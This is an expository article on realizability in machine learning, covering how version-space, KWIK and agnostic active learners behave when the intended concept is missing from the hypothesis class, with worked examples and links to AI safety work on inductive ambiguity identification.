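# Realizability: when the intended concept is missing from a learner's hypothesis set

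## What realizability means and why ambiguity detection depends on it

Realizability is the assumption in machine learning that the rule a person wants a learner to find is among the rules the learner can consider. One family of AI safety proposals relies heavily on this assumption. In these proposals, the learner keeps every rule that fits its data and asks a person for help whenever those rules give different answers. This procedure can identify which of the rules is right, but it is much worse at revealing that all of them are wrong. Researchers in statistics, robotics and AI safety have all run into this problem.

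### Concepts, labels and hypotheses

Suppose a person wants a program to sort photographs by whether they show a tank. Each photograph is an input, and the correct yes or no for it is its label. The intended concept is the sorting the person has in mind, which can be written as a function c that returns the correct label c(x) for every possible input x. The learner cannot inspect c. It gets some labelled examples and looks for a function h that matches them, choosing h from a set of functions called its hypothesis class, H.

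Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, defines the realizable case as one where every concept that might be the true one belongs to the hypothesis class. For a single intended concept c and hypothesis class H, this means that c is a member of H. Diochnos also describes a weaker version, which fixes a probability distribution over inputs and requires only that some hypothesis make no errors on the inputs that occur under it. Such a hypothesis can differ from c on all other inputs. The stronger version is the one that matters for safety, because the worrying mistakes happen on inputs unlike the training data.

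*Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, considers what happens when H contains every possible yes/no function and the learner has no preference among them. The functions that fit the examples disagree on every new input, so the learner can conclude nothing about those inputs. To generalize, it needs either a restriction on H or a preference among the functions in it. Restricting H means assuming, perhaps wrongly, that it still contains the intended concept.

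### The tank parable

The standard illustration of what can go wrong is a story about the US Army, which supposedly trained a neural network to tell photographs of woods with tanks in them from photographs of empty woods. The network did very well, even on pictures held out of training, but it failed completely on a fresh set. Eventually somebody noticed that the tank pictures had been taken on a sunny day and the empty ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect the weather instead of tanks.

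This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions going back to 1992 and traces the story's likely origin to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. A real project of that decade did recognize tanks in aerial photographs, but its published paper mentions no failure. Safety papers have introduced further inconsistencies. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, and Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, both credit a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who had themselves called the story a legend. In the Dreyfus version, the tanks were photographed in sunshine. Soares says it was cloudy, and Taylor and colleagues say the network was telling Soviet tanks from American ones. The story can still illustrate the problem, but it provides no evidence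 of how often such failures occur. Taylor and colleagues also relay an anecdote that is closer to a real case, from the machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich. His laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and its classifier turned out to sort them by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

The parable is useful because the photographs fitted several concepts equally well. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out on his Arbital page *Identifying ambiguous inductions* that a human looking at the labelled pictures might see that they could be about tanks, sunny days or bright images, and could ask which was meant. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had named the task of building this habit into a machine "inductive ambiguity identification" in 2014. Taylor and colleagues later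 put it first among eight research topics. They wanted a classifier that could recognize that its training set had no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and ask about them.

The researchers cared more about goals than about photographs. Soares imagines training a system on cases of happy people, rated highly, and cases of pointless suffering, rated poorly. Those ratings fit the concept the trainers intended, but they also fit "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are valuable", and a system acting on that concept might build animatronic puppets. The trainers could easily leave puppets out of the training set, since nobody would think to include them.

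One commenter on the Arbital page argued that the hard part is motivation rather than learning, because a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two rival classifications. The reply was that a system still using induction to learn what a "user" is, or what a user wants, may not have solved that problem yet.

### Asking where the hypotheses disagree

The most direct way to turn "which of these did you mean?" into an algorithm is to keep all the candidates. The set of hypotheses consistent with every label seen so far is the version space, V. The idea goes back to Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, who discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The inputs on which at least two members of V give different answers form the disagreement region:

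DIS(V) = {x : there are h and h′ in V with h(x) ≠ h′(x)}.

In 1994 David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner proposed a learner that uses this region to decide when to ask for a label. As Dasgupta describes it in *Two faces of active learning*, inputs arrive one at a time. If a new input lies in DIS(V), the learner asks for its label and discards every hypothesis that gave the other answer. If the input lies outside, all the remaining hypotheses agree, and the learner adopts their answer without asking. This can save a lot of labelling. In Dasgupta's simplest example, finding a cut-off point on a line, choosing the questions well reduces the number of labels needed from a million to about twenty.

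Keeping the whole version space also guards against one kind of overconfidence. Dasgupta describes data in four clumps on a line, with 90% of it in the two outermost. A learner that keeps only its best cut-off and requests labels only near it can ignore one of the inner clumps forever and end up with 5% error when 2.5% was achievable. A learner that keeps the version space still has cut-offs on both sides of that clump, so it requests labels there.

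If the intended concept c is in H and every label is truthful, no label can eliminate c, so c stays in V. Whenever the members of V agree on an input, their shared answer is therefore c's answer, and the learner can safely stay silent. *Activized Learning* (2011) includes this condition in its description of the method, calling the version space a set of candidates "guaranteed to contain the target". A related framework, "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, gives stronger guarantees and also assumes that c is in H.

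A single wrong label can make the learner discard the right hypothesis, which leaves it in the same position as a learner that never had it. Statisticians have many ways of handling wrong labels, but the premise that c is in H is harder to check because the learner's own questions do not test it.

### Five rules and a missing concept

For example, suppose each input has three yes/no features, a, b and c, which gives eight possible inputs. We write 110 for the input that has a and b but lacks c. The person's intended concept is "a and b". The learner's class holds five rules: yes when a is present, yes when b is present, yes when c is present, always yes, and always no. None of these rules matches "a and b" on all eight inputs, so realizability fails and the class is misspecified.

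Four inputs arrive in the order 111, 000, 001, 100.

| Input | Rules giving yes | Rules giving no | Person's answer | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | a, b, c, always yes | always no | yes | a, b, c, always yes |
| 000 | always yes | a, b, c | no | a, b, c |
| 001 | c | a, b | no | a, b |
| 100 | a | b | no | b |

Each input split the surviving rules, so the learner asked about each one. The person answered truthfully every time, and every rule the learner eliminated was wrong. Only one rule remains, so the disagreement region is empty and the learner will ask no more questions. It will answer yes to 010 and 011, where the person would have said no. The learner is therefore wrong on two of the eight possible inputs, and the empty disagreement region gives no sign of these errors.

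This is false unanimity, where all the surviving hypotheses agree on an input and all of them are wrong. A label for 010 would have shown that rule b was wrong. Just before the fourth input, 010 was in the disagreement region because rules a and b differ on it. If it had arrived then, the learner would have asked for its label, thrown out b and kept a, which is wrong on 100 and 101 instead. Labels for both 100 and 010 would have eliminated both rules, but the learner would not request the second label because the first, whichever it was, would have ended the disagreement.

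The same thing holds for any class of yes/no rules. In the textbook account of version spaces, if V becomes empty, the target concept is not in H. But a learner that asks only when surviving rules disagree can never empty V, because at least one rule will match whichever answer comes back. The textbook gives the example of a program learning which articles a user reads. After five examples, two rules remain, "crime" and "crime and not local". V becomes empty if the user then reads an article about music that has nothing to do with crime. But both rules predict that the user will skip that article, so a learner that asks only on disagreement would not ask about it. It would discover that the target concept is missing only if the label reached it some other way.

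The learner can do worse than two errors in eight. If it receives 111, 000, 100 and 010, in that order, it again queries all four and gets truthful answers, but the only rule left is c. That rule uses a feature the person does not care about and is wrong on half of the possible inputs, while the discarded rules a and b are each wrong on only a quarter.

If the class also contains the intended concept, "a and b", as a sixth rule, then both b and "a and b" remain after the original four inputs. They differ on 010 and 011, so the learner asks about whichever arrives first, drops b, and is right about everything from then on. Without the sixth rule, the learner never asks that question and doesn't reach the right answer.

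The harm from the two errors depends on how often 010 and 011 occur. If they never occur, rule b makes no errors in practice, and the weaker kind of realizability that Diochnos describes holds. Similarly, as long as the tanks in the pictures appear only in sunshine, a class containing only brightness rules has a member that makes no errors. That rule starts to make errors when the weather changes.

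In a version of the tank story on Arbital, the learner asks the user questions, but they don't help. Brightness is a simple concept, so the learner picks it up first. To locate the boundary precisely, it shows the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user, who doesn't know what the learner is testing, truthfully labels them all "not tanks", and the learner concludes that only very bright pictures count as tanks. All its questions were about the brightness threshold. Showing the user a tank in poor light would have been useful, but the learner had no other hypothesis that would lead it to ask that question.

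### Three ways to miss a concept

In the five-rule example, the learner cannot represent the intended concept. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a physical case in which a person pushes a robot to make it keep farther away from her, but none of the robot's possible objectives can refer to distance from people. The robot has to explain the push with the objectives it has, so it can change its behaviour in ways she never intended. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) finds the same weakness in learning from demonstrations. In both settings, tracking uncertainty does not help, because the uncertainty is only about which of the available hypotheses is correct.

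Some researchers expect this to be the normal situation for any learner that has to model the world. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk that MIRI published, argues that the universe will not be in the hypothesis class because the hypotheses have to fit inside the learner. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* adds that a learner that is part of the world would also need a complete model of itself. These arguments are strong for complete models of the world but weaker for a single concept, which may be small even when the world is not. Representing "contains a tank" does not require a model of the universe, though representing "an outcome the operators would endorse" might require much of one.

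A concept can also be in the class and still be missing in practice, because training or search never reaches it. Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests on its features, can represent any yes/no function of those features. Yet a procedure that grows a single tree from the top down returns whichever tree its search leads to. In the small example, suppose the class includes "a and b" but the search tries only one-feature rules and the two constant ones. That learner would ask the same four questions and make the same two mistakes. The effective hypothesis class, the part that training or search actually reaches, is what matters, and it can be much smaller than the class on paper. The legendary tank network may well have been able to represent tanks, but brightness was easier to find and already fit the data.

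The remaining possibility is that the intended concept has no settled meaning for the new input. Soares considers a system trained to make diamond, with labels that depend on counting carbon atoms. The system later adopts a theory of physics in which atoms are no longer basic objects. People would have little trouble saying what should count as carbon in the new theory. In other cases, people may never have decided how the concept applies, and then no hypothesis, inside or outside the class, can already contain the answer. Asking the person is still sensible, but they will have to decide before they can give a label.

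## Learners that must know what they know

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined KWIK learning, in which a learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", which it can do only a limited number of times. They wanted it for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting, because an agent that can tell which parts of its environment it has learned can explore the rest. The definition also shows which guarantees a learner that asks for help can have when its hypothesis class is wrong.

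### The protocol

Before a run starts, the learner and its environment both know the hypothesis class H and two numbers. The first, ε, is the largest error that still counts as accurate, and the second, δ, is the largest acceptable probability that the run fails. The environment then picks a target function h\*, which plays the part of the intended concept. It can pick whichever target is worst for the learner. After that, the run repeats these steps:

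1. The environment chooses an input x, again as unhelpfully as it likes, and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner outputs either a prediction or "don't know", written ⊥.
3. If the learner predicts, its prediction must be within ε of h\*(x). One worse prediction makes the whole run a failure.
4. If the learner outputs ⊥, it sees the correct output, or a noisy observation of it.

The number of "don't knows" in a run must stay within a bound B(ε, δ). Ideally this bound grows only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H.

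The two numbers matter most when observations are noisy. Li and colleagues give the example of estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. The learner outputs "don't know" before each of the first (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) flips, then uses their average as its estimate. To get within 0.05 of the truth (ε = 0.05) with a 5% chance of failure (δ = 0.05), it needs about 738 flips.

With exact observations and a finite class, a learner can use Li and colleagues' enumeration algorithm. It handles the version space as Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's learner does, but outputs "don't know" where that learner would ask for a label. The label observed after each "don't know" rules out at least one hypothesis, and no disagreement is possible once one hypothesis remains, so the algorithm outputs "don't know" at most |H| − 1 times. For the five rules in the earlier example the limit is four, and the learner in that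 example reached it before making its first error.

The algorithm includes a check for an empty version space, which would prove that the target is not in H. The check never fires for yes/no rules, because a learner that asks only when its hypotheses disagree cannot empty its version space. With more possible outputs it can fire, so a learner that predicts numbers may discover through its own questions that its class is bad. If one hypothesis gives 3, another gives 5 and the correct output is 4, the answer rules out both. Li and colleagues describe a learner that predicts distances to an unknown point on a plane, where each observation narrows the point down to a circle. Two circles that did not meet would prove that no such point exists.

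### What happens when the target is outside the class

Li and colleagues require accurate predictions only if h\* is in H, but they limit the number of "don't knows" whether or not it is. Once a misspecified learner reaches that limit, it has to answer every further input, and the definition of a KWIK learner doesn't restrict how wrong those answers can be. A better algorithm would not avoid this problem, because it follows from that definition.

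The exception is a learner allowed to output "don't know" once for every possible input. Li and colleagues' memorization algorithm outputs "don't know" the first time it receives each input and afterwards repeats the output it observed. With exact observations it is never wrong, whatever H contains, because it never generalizes. On the eight inputs of the five-rule example, it would output "don't know" eight times and make no errors.

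That is practical for eight inputs but rarely for a realistic number. In another of the paper's examples, a bar has one patron who starts fights (the instigator) and another who prevents them (the peacemaker), and the owner wants to predict which groups of patrons will fight. Ten patrons can form 1,024 groups, and memorization might need to see them all. With enumeration, the learner says "don't know" at most 89 times, because there are only 90 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker. If the bar has two instigators, none of the 90 hypotheses is right, but the learner still stops saying "don't know" after at most 89 times.

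Without the limit, a learner that output "don't know" for every input would qualify, and an agent that explored whenever the learner output "don't know" might never stop exploring. A learner can stay within the limit only because H rules out most possibilities.

### Calculated answers

Li and colleagues' main example shows how much a learner can gain from a good hypothesis class. An agent repeatedly travels across a small network by one of three paths. Each edge has three yes/no features, written as a vector such as [1, 0, 0], and its cost is a weighted sum of those features. The agent knows the features but not the weights, which are [1, 2, 0].

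The agent first takes the middle path, which has the fewest edges, at a total cost of 13. It has seen that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An ordinary regression might produce the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit both observations. With those weights, the other two paths would each have a predicted cost of 14, so the agent would take the middle path forever.

A KWIK learner works out which costs the data determine. The bottom path includes an edge with features [0, 1, 1]. Subtracting one observed vector from the other gives this vector, so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2, and the bottom path must cost 14. The top path includes edges with features [0, 0, 1], which no combination of the observed vectors can produce, so the learner can't determine their cost. The agent therefore tries that path and finds that it costs 12, the lowest of the three. With d features, an agent that works this way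 takes a suboptimal path at most d times.

The calculation for the bottom path depends on the assumption that costs are weighted sums. If they aren't, the edge [0, 1, 1] could have any cost, and the agent would never cross it to find out, because it already treats it as known that the bottom path is worse.

In the paper, Li and colleagues show how to combine learners with an example in which this kind of confidence goes wrong. One learner assumes that the output is the distance from x to some unknown point on a line, and the other assumes that it is a straight-line function of x. Both observe that input 2 gives 2 and input 8 gives 4. For input 1, the distance learner places the point at 4 and predicts 3, while the straight-line learner finds a slope of 1/3 and predicts 5/3. Each prediction is certain under that learner's assumption. Because the predictions disagree, the combined learner outputs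 "don't know", receives the correct answer, 3, and drops the straight-line learner.

The straight-line learner would have answered 5/3 if it had been working alone. The combined learner said "don't know" only because a second class gave a different answer. Adding a class this way requires few extra "don't knows", since the combined learner needs at most the sum of its members' allowances, plus one for each class after the first. But it protects against one member's mistake only when another member doesn't make the same mistake.

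### The price of never being wrong

Even when the class contains the target concept, a learner that must avoid every mistake can need a very large number of "don't knows". In the five-rule example, the missing concept was "a and b". This is a conjunction, which gives "yes" only when every feature on some list is present. One fix is to let the learner consider all conjunctions. Li and colleagues compare two learners for this class when there are n features. A learner that can make mistakes guesses "no" whenever it is unsure, and makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need a number of "don't knows" that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2).

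With twenty features, there are 184,756 inputs that have exactly ten of them. For each of these inputs, the conjunction of its ten features labels that input "yes" and all the others "no". Suppose the learner sees these inputs one after another and the correct label is always "no". However many it has seen, the conjunction that picks out the next one still fits all the data, so the learner has to say "don't know" again. It could do this 184,756 times, whereas the learner that guesses "no" would be right every time.

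Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give an even starker example in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. Each rule in their class gives "yes" for exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs. A learner that guesses "no" makes one mistake, which reveals the whole rule, but a KWIK learner may need to say "don't know" 2ⁿ − 1 times.

This is a serious obstacle to having a person answer the "don't knows". *Reliable prediction*, an essay on this use of KWIK learning, describes a learner that consults a set of experts, answers if the ones with good records agree to within ε, and otherwise asks a human. The essay concedes that it is hard to prove KWIK guarantees for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors. Human values are unlikely to fit into either. So in practice, designers who want a guarantee will tend to choose small, simple classes, which are the most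 likely to leave out the intended concept.

### Unanimous prediction

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, applied the idea to a system that translates questions about geography into the symbols of a database query. The system follows what they call the unanimity principle: it answers only when every model consistent with the training data gives the same output. They prove that every answer is correct if the model family is well specified, meaning that it contains the true mapping from words to symbols. No other method that is always correct can answer more questions with the same family, because at least two consistent models disagree on every remaining question and either might be right.

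There can be infinitely many consistent models, so the system can't check them one at a time. Khani and colleagues represent each model as a table of numbers that records how many times each word contributes each symbol. Every training example then becomes a set of linear equations, and if the tables can contain fractions, the consistent ones form a convex region. The system picks one table inside this region and a second at random from a small ball around the first. If some tables in the region disagree about a new question, the tables that agree with the first one form a slice of the ball with no thickness, and a random point has zero probability of landing on it. So if the two chosen tables agree, then with probability 1 every table in the region does. This guarantee depends on the linear structure, and doesn't extend to agreement between, say, two separately trained neural networks.

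Allowing fractions adds models that cannot be true, since no word contributes half a symbol. This is safe because adding models can only make unanimity rarer, so the system answers fewer questions but is still right about the ones it answers.

Khani and colleagues tested the system on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography paired with their database queries. They trained on 600 and tested on 280, using a version that also allows negative numbers in the table. This version answers a question exactly when it can build the question by adding and subtracting training questions. "Area of Ohio", for example, is "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa". The system recovered the right set of symbols for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%, and it gave no wrong answers. The best parser of the time scored 91.1% on both precision and recall, but it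 could not guarantee that any particular answer was correct.

The guarantee didn't strictly apply to this test either. Khani and colleagues acknowledge that their modelling assumptions are false for real language, so the lack of errors is an experimental result and doesn't follow from the proof. Fifty-nine percent of 280 questions is about 165 complete queries. Zero errors in 165 is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 2%, even if future questions resemble the test set.

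The researchers also took several steps to make the family fit. In "largest river" the word "largest" should become the symbol for longest, but in "largest city" it should become the symbol for biggest. A system that used single words as its units and had seen "largest city", "city" and "river" would calculate "largest river" as "largest city" minus "city" plus "river", and get the wrong symbol. Every consistent model would give the same wrong answer. Khani and colleagues avoided this by using pairs of adjacent words instead. Allowing negative numbers also helped, because one symbol appears in every query except those for sentences with a proper noun, and a table can express this only if proper nouns can subtract the symbol. Finally, they removed any training example that their fitted model could not reproduce exactly.

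These were sensible repairs, and I think they explain much of the result. People who understood the task noticed where the family was wrong and fixed it; the unanimity check did not find those problems. The researchers also propose letting the system choose its own training questions, requesting an answer only when the existing examples don't determine it. That halved the number of labels needed, but it also skips every label that could show the linear assumption to be false.

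### Trading mistakes for fewer questions

Sayedi and colleagues relax KWIK learning by allowing up to k mistakes. For a finite class H, their learner needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) "don't knows". With a million hypotheses, the enumeration algorithm may need 999,999. Allowing one mistake lowers the bound to 2,000, and allowing two lowers it to 300.

If the learner is allowed one mistake, it counts how many surviving hypotheses give each answer. If the minority has fewer than √|H| members, the learner predicts the majority's answer. Otherwise it says "don't know". Every "don't know" then removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so there are at most √|H| of them before the first mistake. After a mistake, only the minority survives, and the enumeration algorithm can handle the remaining questions with fewer than √|H| more "don't know" answers.

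Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to go up floor by floor. With a second egg, you can risk breaking the first, so you can skip floors, and about √(2n) drops are enough for n floors. A slightly improved version of their learner achieves the same figure, √(2|H|).

The bound on mistakes assumes that the target is in H, as in ordinary KWIK learning. If it isn't, the learner can make more than k mistakes. The learner also answers some questions on which its hypotheses disagree, so it depends on this assumption even more than the enumeration algorithm does.

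However, Sayedi and colleagues also show their learner the correct label after every input, including the ones it answered. When the target is in H, this makes no difference to the enumeration algorithm, because a label that matches a unanimous prediction eliminates nothing. But in the five-rule example, where the target is missing from H, the learner would make one mistake, on 010 or 011, and the correct label would then prove that its class is wrong.

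A weather forecaster gets those labels by waiting a day, but a system trying to learn what a person meant gets them only if the person checks every answer, which is the work that asking selectively was supposed to save.

### Allowing for a class that is nearly right

A different relaxation drops the assumption that the target is in H. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) allow nonzero approximation error, so the learner may be unable to represent its environment exactly. They show that an efficient learner of this kind still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, which was the original purpose of KWIK. But they find that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even on simple problems.

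The path-cost example shows why approximation error causes trouble. Suppose every edge's true cost is within 0.5 of some weighted sum. The learner inferred a cost of 2 for the edge [0, 1, 1] by subtracting one observation from another. Each observation could be off by 0.5, and so could the new edge, so an answer that used to be exact could now be wrong by 1.5. Inferences that combine more observations can have larger errors. To stay accurate, a learner has to request many outputs that it could previously have calculated.

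For yes/no rules, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, measure misspecification by counting exceptions, assuming that the target differs from some hypothesis in H on at most l inputs. Allowing even one exception can break the KWIK guarantee. Suppose H contains a single rule, the supply of new inputs is unlimited, and the target differs from the rule on at most one of them. Any new input might be the exception, so a learner that must never be wrong has to say "don't know" to every new input. If the exception never appears, this goes on forever. More generally, they show that for some classes, a learner that guarantees fewer than l mistakes can be forced into any number of "don't knows".

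The learner does better if it is allowed at least l mistakes, where l is the number of possible exceptions. For a finite class H, Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm keeps the total number of mistakes and "don't knows" within e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l)), where k is the number of mistakes allowed and e is about 2.718. With 1,000 hypotheses and two possible exceptions, the bound is about 8,155 if two mistakes are allowed and about 136 if four are allowed.

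The algorithm achieves this by adding to H every rule that differs from one of its members on up to l inputs. The enlarged class contains the target, so realizability holds again, but the designer has to know l in advance. That seems reasonable for a rule with a few odd exceptions, but much less so when the learner has the wrong concept altogether. A brightness rule differs from "contains a tank" on every picture of a tank in dim light, and nobody could list those exceptions or tolerate one mistake for each.

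*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) drops the requirement that every prediction be accurate. It assigns losses to mistakes and abstentions, and treats KWIK learning as the special case in which a mistake has infinite loss and the learner sees every label. With finite losses, it can drop the realizability assumption and guarantee bounds on regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best competitor it could have followed. These bounds hold even when the hypothesis class is bad, but they only limit how much worse the learner does than that competitor. If the best available rule is wrong on a quarter of the inputs, a learner with no regret can be too.

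## Active learning when no hypothesis is correct

In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs a person will label. Since 2006, researchers have designed agnostic active learners, which work even if the intended concept is missing from the hypothesis class. Their guarantees compare them with the best hypothesis in the class, without assuming that any hypothesis is correct. They are much harder to mislead than a learner that discards a hypothesis after one contrary label, but they can still return the wrong concept while meeting their guarantees.

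### Inferred labels

*Activized Learning* describes the Cohn–Atlas–Ladner learner as "mellow" because it doesn't look for especially informative questions. It only skips those on which all hypotheses in its version space agree, and infers the label from their shared answer.

When the intended concept is in the class and the person's labels are truthful, the inferred labels are all correct, and the learner can also bound the error of its final hypothesis. A surviving hypothesis can differ from the intended concept only inside the disagreement region, because the intended concept also survives. Its error rate is therefore at most the probability that a new input lands in that region. *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) uses this fact to show that the error can fall exponentially with the number of labels, because each batch of labels halves the region.

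Without realizability, neither the inferred labels nor this limit on the error is reliable. In the five-rule example, where the class lacks the intended concept "a and b", the disagreement region ends up empty. The calculation then gives an error rate of zero, whether the remaining rule is b or the even less accurate c.

### Waiting for statistical evidence

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, pointed out that when no hypothesis is perfect, a single contrary label is not a good reason to discard one. Even the best hypothesis will sometimes be wrong, and a learner that acts on single labels may throw it out. Their algorithm, A² (short for "agnostic active"), assumes only that inputs come independently from a fixed probability distribution D. It works as follows:

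1. Draw random inputs from D, skip any on which all the remaining hypotheses agree, and ask the person to label the rest.
2. From these labels, calculate a lower and an upper bound on each hypothesis's error rate within the disagreement region. All of these bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. Discard a hypothesis only if its lower bound is above another hypothesis's upper bound.
4. When the probability of the disagreement region has fallen by half, start a new round with fresh labels from the smaller region.
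5. Take the gap between the lowest upper bound and the lowest lower bound, and multiply it by the probability of the disagreement region. Stop when the result is at most ε, and return the hypothesis with the lowest upper bound.

As long as the bounds hold, step 3 can't remove the best hypothesis, because its lower bound is never above its true error rate and every other hypothesis's upper bound is at least that high. Step 1 has to draw questions at random from the region because a hypothesis can do badly on hand-picked questions and still be the best one overall.

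Skipping the inputs outside the region is legitimate because of a simple decomposition. If R is the disagreement region, the error rate of a hypothesis h is

err(h) = P(R) · err(h inside R) + (1 − P(R)) · err(h outside R).

All the surviving hypotheses give the same answers outside R, so the last term is the same for each of them and doesn't affect which is best. A² therefore never has to estimate this term, even though it measures how often they unanimously give a wrong answer. For some classes, A² can find a nearly best hypothesis with fewer labels than it would need to measure that hypothesis's error rate, a consequence Balcan and colleagues call "almost contradictory".

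Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni later designed an agnostic algorithm that infers some labels and requires all later hypotheses to match them. Hanneke explains that the inferred label is the best hypothesis's answer, and calls it a "denoised" version of the true label. That description fits if the two labels differ because the person made a random slip, but if they differ because the class lacks the intended concept, the person's label was right and the "denoised" one is wrong. The theory doesn't separate the two cases, and Balcan and colleagues list a mismatch between class and target as one of several sources of noise.

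### What the labels cost

The cost of this caution depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks as the learner closes in on the best hypothesis, h\*. Hanneke measures this with the disagreement coefficient, θ. Let B(h\*, r) be the set of hypotheses that differ from h\* on at most a share r of inputs. Then

θ = the largest value, over all r > 0, of P(DIS(B(h\*, r))) / r.

For a cut-off point on a line with evenly spread inputs, hypotheses within r of the best one disagree only in a strip of width 2r around it, so θ is 2. For intervals, θ can be much larger. If the best hypothesis gives "yes" on a stretch covering 1% of the line, a tiny interval anywhere else differs from it on barely more than 1% of inputs. For every input, at least one of these tiny intervals disagrees with the best hypothesis, so θ is 100.

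Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, give one of the best general bounds for this type of learner. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of labels it needs is at most

d · θ · (ln(1/ε) + ν²/ε²).

Learning from randomly chosen labelled examples takes about d(ν + ε)/ε² labels, where ν is the error rate of the best hypothesis and ε is how far the learner's error rate may exceed ν. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination (2 for the five rules).

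Suppose ε is 1%. If the class contains a perfect hypothesis, ν is zero and the expression in brackets is about 4.6, compared with 100 for random examples. If the best hypothesis is wrong a quarter of the time, the expression rises to about 630, compared with 2,600 for random examples, so a θ slightly above 4 cancels the advantage of active learning.

No algorithm can avoid the ν²/ε² term in general. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, credit Matti Kääriäinen with showing in 2006 that misspecification can make this term unavoidable even when every label is correct. A class of two hypotheses is enough. Suppose they give opposite answers on a large set of inputs, and the intended concept agrees with the first on 51% of them. To a learner that samples the set at random, the labels look like flips of a slightly biased coin,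 and detecting a bias that small takes on the order of 10,000 flips.

If the two hypotheses differed on only a few inputs, the learner could get all of those inputs labelled. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show that exponential savings for every input distribution require a fixed limit on how many inputs any two hypotheses can disagree about, and many natural classes have no such limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) suggests that active learning could have a significant advantage when each input has one fixed label, but leaves the general question to future work. A consistent person whose concept is missing from the class gives each input one fixed label, so the theory of that case is unfinished.

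Other work has reduced the dependence on θ. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, give an example with N hypotheses and two kinds of input. Each of the first N inputs gets a "yes" from only one hypothesis, and a hypothesis's labels on a few further inputs give its number in binary. With 1,024 hypotheses, the labels of ten such further inputs identify the right one, but a disagreement-based learner samples almost uniformly at first because its hypotheses disagree about every input. Price and Zhou's algorithm gives each hypothesis a weight, reduces the weight by about 18% for each wrong answer, and spreads its queries over the inputs that best divide the total weight. If the best possible algorithm needs m\* labels, theirs needs at most about m\* log|H|. However, it must be given the input distribution in advance, and ε must be at least a constant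 multiple of the best hypothesis's error rate, so the guarantee is weak when the class is a poor fit.

In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025), Hanneke removed θ from the leading term. He proved that this term is always smaller for active learning than for learning from random examples, by a factor proportional to ν. This settled a question that had been central to the field for two decades, but the result concerns only the number of labels, and the learner still aims for the best hypothesis in the class.

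When the class does contain a correct hypothesis, an agnostic learner can need far more labels than one that assumes realizability. Katz-Samuels, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting*, found classes for which any agnostic active learner needs around √n labels for a pool of n inputs, while a learner that assumes realizability needs around log n. For a million inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is a thousand labels instead of twenty. Designers who are confident in their class therefore have a good reason to assume realizability, but if they're wrong, they lose the protection that A² provides.

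### Near-best and still wrong

The agnostic guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned hypothesis has an error rate of at most ν + ε on inputs drawn from D. It doesn't limit ν or restrict which inputs the errors fall on.

In the five-rule example, suppose all eight inputs are equally likely. Always yes is wrong on three quarters of them and rule c on half. Rules a, b and always no are each wrong on a quarter, so ν is 25%. With a standard 95% confidence bound, about 170 random labels put each estimated error rate within 12.5 percentage points of the true rate, which is roughly enough to rule out c. A² therefore avoids the worst result of the Cohn–Atlas–Ladner learner, which could end up with c after four labels.

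The three remaining rules are tied, so A² continues until it can guarantee that its choice is nearly as good as the best. For ε = 5%, this takes at least about 2,400 labels. It then returns whichever rule did best in the sample. If that rule is "always no", the learner will answer "no" to 110 and 111, the only two inputs for which the person would say "yes". This still satisfies the guarantee, because the rule has no excess error.

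The estimated error rates would settle near 25%, so the learner's records would contain evidence of a problem. But A² isn't designed to flag it, and a careless labeller could produce similar rates.

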